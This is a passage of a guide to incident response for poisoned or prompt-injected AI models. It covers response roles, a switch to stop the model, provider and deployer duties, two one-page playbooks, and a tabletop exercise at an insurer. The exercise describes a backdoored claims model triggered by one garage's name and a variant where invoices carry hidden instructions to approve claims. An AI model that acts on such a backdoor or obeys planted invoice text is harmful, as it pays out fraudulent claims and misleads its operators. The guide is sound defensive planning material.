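In a sample table of roles from the Coalition for Secure AI, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, and the legal team advises. The table leaves out the manager whose work depends on the model. That manager knows what losses stopping it will cause and is most likely to object, so planners should settle any disagreement with the manager before an incident.

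The plan can give the person on call limited authority to act without further approval. At the insurer, for instance, the duty engineer could stop automatic payments for up to 24 hours, but only the incident commander could extend the stop or shut the model down. The plan should name a deputy for each role and make clear that consulting the lawyers doesn't mean waiting for their permission.

Whoever has the authority to stop the model also needs a quick technical way to do it. Changing code and waiting for a release would take longer than 15 minutes. The insurer needs a switch outside the model that sends every claim to staff, and the duty engineer needs the access rights to use it at night.

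### People and a fallback

Security analysts can save logs and search for intruders, but someone else usually has to compare checkpoints or judge whether a retrained model is fit for use. OWASP suggests 5 to 7 people, some holding two roles, for an organisation with fewer than 200 employees. For 200 to 2,000 employees, it suggests 8 to 15 people, including machine-learning engineers and data scientists who take weekly turns on call. It suggests several specialist teams for larger or regulated organisations.

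These numbers are rules of thumb. A firm of 30 people that uses one hosted chatbot doesn't need a group of five for AI incidents, but it does need the name of an outside specialist and an agreement on fees. The firm should find that person before an incident, because it can't easily judge who is competent during one.

Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, because finding out why a system failed can take weeks. The plan describes what to do with the system during that time. The insurer's plan would specify which staff take over the model's claims and what happens to claims that nobody can handle on time.

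Someone has to test the fallback, because a plan for manual work can look sound and still fail. The staff who used to do the job may have left, lost their access rights or never learned the current rules. The insurer could send all claims to people for one day each quarter and measure the backlog. If the fallback is another model, the test should also check that it has a different base model.

### What different organisations can do

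The Coalition for Secure AI divides responsibility between providers, who secure the model and the systems that run it, and consumers, who control prompts, filters and monitoring in their own applications. A deployer that fine-tunes a model has both roles, because it depends on someone else's base model but is the only organisation that can investigate its own training data.

| Task | Provider | Deployer that fine-tunes | Deployer that only buys access |
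|---|---|---|---|
| Save evidence | Weights, training data, code and logs | The base model, its own data and checkpoints, and logs | Prompts, outputs, dates and version names |
| Find the source of poisoning | Search the whole training history | Test the base model, then its own data and code | Send test cases to the provider |
| Contain poisoning | Withdraw the version from all customers | Stop its own model or remove the adapter | Cut permissions or change models |
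| Repair poisoning | Roll back or retrain | Fine-tune a clean base model again | Wait for the provider or leave |
| Contain an injection | Improve the model's resistance and shared filters | Block the source, clean its stores and limit tools | The same, within its own application |

A deployer that fine-tunes a model can also find out who has to act by comparing it early on with the untouched base model. If both models misbehave in the same way, the deployer should warn its supplier. Otherwise, it should examine its own data, code and people.

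OWASP advises customers that only buy access to a model to suspend its use, reassess every output from the affected period, and check those outputs with another provider's model. It also advises changing access keys, which helps if someone stole them but doesn't change what the model has learned. Before using the model again, the customer should ask the provider for a written statement of what it fixed and which risks remain.

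Customers can also send the same harmless test prompts to the provider's model every day and compare the answers. A sudden change may mean that the provider updated the model without announcing it. These tests are unlikely to reveal a dormant backdoor.

The deployer is usually better placed than the provider to respond to prompt injection, because the deployer controls the documents, memories and tools around the model. For example, it can cut off an email tool in minutes without the provider's help.

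### Two one-page playbooks

These playbooks assume the plan already covers the inventory, roles, severity and legal deadlines. An organisation would replace the job titles with names and phone numbers.

| | Model poisoning | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Start when | A credible warning names a model or dataset in use, a model file changes without approval, or one input repeatedly causes harm in a clean session | An attacker's text makes the system use a tool, reveal information or save a memory |
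| First hour | Save the weights, template, settings and logs, and suspend log deletion. Pause training and updates. Stop the model from paying, sending or running anything. Do not reinstall the same file. | Save the session, the planted text and the memory, and suspend log deletion. Cut off the tools that the attack used. Block the source. Cancel any password or key that the system revealed. |
| First day | Find every copy and every model built from it. Repeat the behaviour on an isolated machine and try it on a known-good version. Start the fallback. List the decisions at risk. Brief the lawyers. | Find every session that read the text. Remove it, and anything that repeats it, from memories and knowledge bases. Establish what the system sent or changed. Ask whether anyone has trained on the logs. Brief the lawyers. |
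| Closing test | The replacement comes from a source that the team has checked. The attack fails in varied tests on real tasks, and ordinary work still succeeds. Staff have finished reviewing past decisions. | The attack and reworded versions of it fail in new sessions. Related questions bring back no planted memory. Code outside the model blocks the harmful action even if the model attempts it. |
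| Owner | The head of machine learning, or the manager who chose the model | The manager of the application |

The poisoning playbook warns against reinstalling the same file because staff who are used to repairing damaged software may do it out of habit.

The closing test for injection includes a check outside the model because a model that resists ten attacks may still fail on the eleventh. The tester should assume that an injection has succeeded and request the forbidden action directly. If the email tool still sends a customer's file to an unknown address, the application is not ready, even if the model resisted every attack.

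A team that can't tell which attack it faces should follow the first-hour steps in both playbooks. These steps don't conflict, and most save evidence or reduce what the system can do. The team can then repeat the input in a clean setup. If the behaviour stops, the team can add the documents and memories back one at a time to find the one responsible.

If someone has already fine-tuned a model on logs that contain the injected text, the owner of the injection case should open a poisoning case for that model.

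### A tabletop exercise for the insurer

In-Q-Tel runs tabletop exercises as 60-minute role-play sessions about a fictional AI system. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting fake videos, just as a government needs to know whether a particular video is real. Brennen describes the sessions as practice in making decisions, and the insurer's exercise works the same way. Its players are the incident commander, the head of claims, a machine-learning engineer, a security analyst, a lawyer and a press officer, and a facilitator gives them new facts every ten minutes.

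| Time | Facts released | Decision | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | A researcher emails that a claims model on a public website has a backdoor. The message includes a file hash but no trigger. | Is this an incident, and who leads? | Waiting for proof |
| Monday, 9:30 | The hash matches the insurer's model. A fraud team is also trying out a compressed copy, which has a different hash. | Which systems should the team restrict? | Searching only for the exact hash |
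| Monday, 11:00 | The model approves 180 claims a day by itself. The head of claims objects to stopping it, and the incident commander's boss is on a flight. | Who can stop the payments, and for how long? | Arguing about whether the researcher is right |
| Monday, 15:00 | A malware scan finds nothing. An engineer offers to reinstall the model from its original page by 17:00. | What will handle claims tomorrow? | Reinstalling the backdoor |
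| Tuesday, 10:00 | In the stored prompts, the model approved 39 of 40 claims that mention one garage. The prompts go back only 60 days, but the model has run for 120. | Which past claims should staff review first? | Checking only that garage, or only those 60 days |
| Monday, a week later | A replacement passes its tests. Managers want full automation back, and a journalist asks how many payments were wrong. | Should the service restart, and can the case close? | Closing the case before the review is complete |

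Nobody has measured how often real teams make these mistakes. The mistakes follow from how a poisoned model differs from ordinary software. A facilitator should also watch for others.

At 9:00, a good team opens a case for suspected poisoning, looks up the hash in the inventory, and suspends log deletion. The insurer deletes each prompt after 60 days, so a team that forgets to suspend deletion until the following Monday loses another seven days of prompts, covering about 2,100 claims. The facilitator should note whether anyone mentions suspending deletion without a hint.

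The compressed copy tests whether the inventory records where models came from. If the players can't find out who made the copy, the facilitator should let them struggle for a few minutes. Their difficulty is a useful result, because the insurer would have the same trouble in a real incident.

At 11:00, the players have to act without knowing whether the researcher is right. They can reuse the earlier comparison between the cost of extra staff and the possible losses. If they raise the chance of a backdoor from 20% to 50%, the break-even point falls from £20,000 a week to £8,000. Six bad approvals at £1,500 each would exceed that. If the head of claims disputes any of these figures, the group should change them and recalculate. This is more productive than debating whether the model is "really" poisoned.

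When the players consider the engineer's 15:00 offer, they should notice that the researcher's warning is about the published file itself. The offer is tempting because it would satisfy everyone by the end of the day. If the insurer has no known-good version and no other model ready, staff will handle claims on Tuesday.

On Tuesday, the players learn about the garage, and many groups will want to search only for its name. The prompts from the first 60 days are gone, but the insurer still has its claim and payment records. If the garage sent claims at the same rate throughout, those 60 days probably include about 40 more. Staff should also check other garages in case there is a second trigger.

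The lawyer needs to speak long before the last stage, because no customer data has leaked and some players may conclude that the insurer has nobody to tell. The lawyer should explain which reporting deadlines might already be running, and the press officer should have a statement that doesn't guess at the number of bad payments. At the end, the service can restart in a limited form, but the review continues and the case stays open.

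The insurer should later run a version of the exercise with a different cause. An auditor reports the 39 approvals, and the researcher's email never arrives. The garage has put hidden instructions in its invoices for the model to approve the claim. If the players remove the invoice but keep the garage's name, the approvals return to normal. The right response is to block the garage's documents and change how the system reads invoices, and the insurer can keep its model. A group that has only memorised the first exercise will replace the model and go on accepting the invoices.

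The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, each covering a different type of attack. That schedule is reasonable for a company whose models make thousands of decisions. A small firm that uses AI to draft letters could add one AI scenario to its yearly security exercise.

### Do such plans and exercises work?

There is very little direct evidence that this guidance improves incident response. It rests mainly on expert judgement, and its publishers don't compare teams that had a poisoning playbook with teams that didn't. CISA used its two exercises to find opportunities for sharing information and to work out how government and companies should cooperate. That can improve a plan, but it doesn't measure whether people respond better afterwards.

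Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. The experts were ranking things that the field still needs to develop, which suggests that they consider the work on playbooks unfinished.

The Coalition for Secure AI includes a case showing that an organisation can have a respected framework and useful records and still fail to act on them. In 2019, an attacker took personal data on more than 106 million people from the US bank Capital One. The bank had formally adopted NIST's cybersecurity framework and had logs of the intrusion, but nobody detected or responded to it in real time. This was an ordinary cloud breach, so it isn't evidence about poisoning in particular.

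A technical drill gives an organisation better evidence about its own plan. An engineer plants a harmless backdoor in an isolated copy of a model and adds 40 marked bad decisions to a copy of the decision records. The response team starts with only a vague complaint. The organisation can then record how long the team took to cut the model's permissions, whether it found a hidden second copy, and how many of the 40 decisions it recovered.

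A single drill could go well by luck, and the people who took part will recognise the next one. Repeating it with a different team and trigger, and sometimes with no backdoor, would give a fairer result. The runs without a backdoor matter because a team that replaces the model after every complaint would pass every run that has one.
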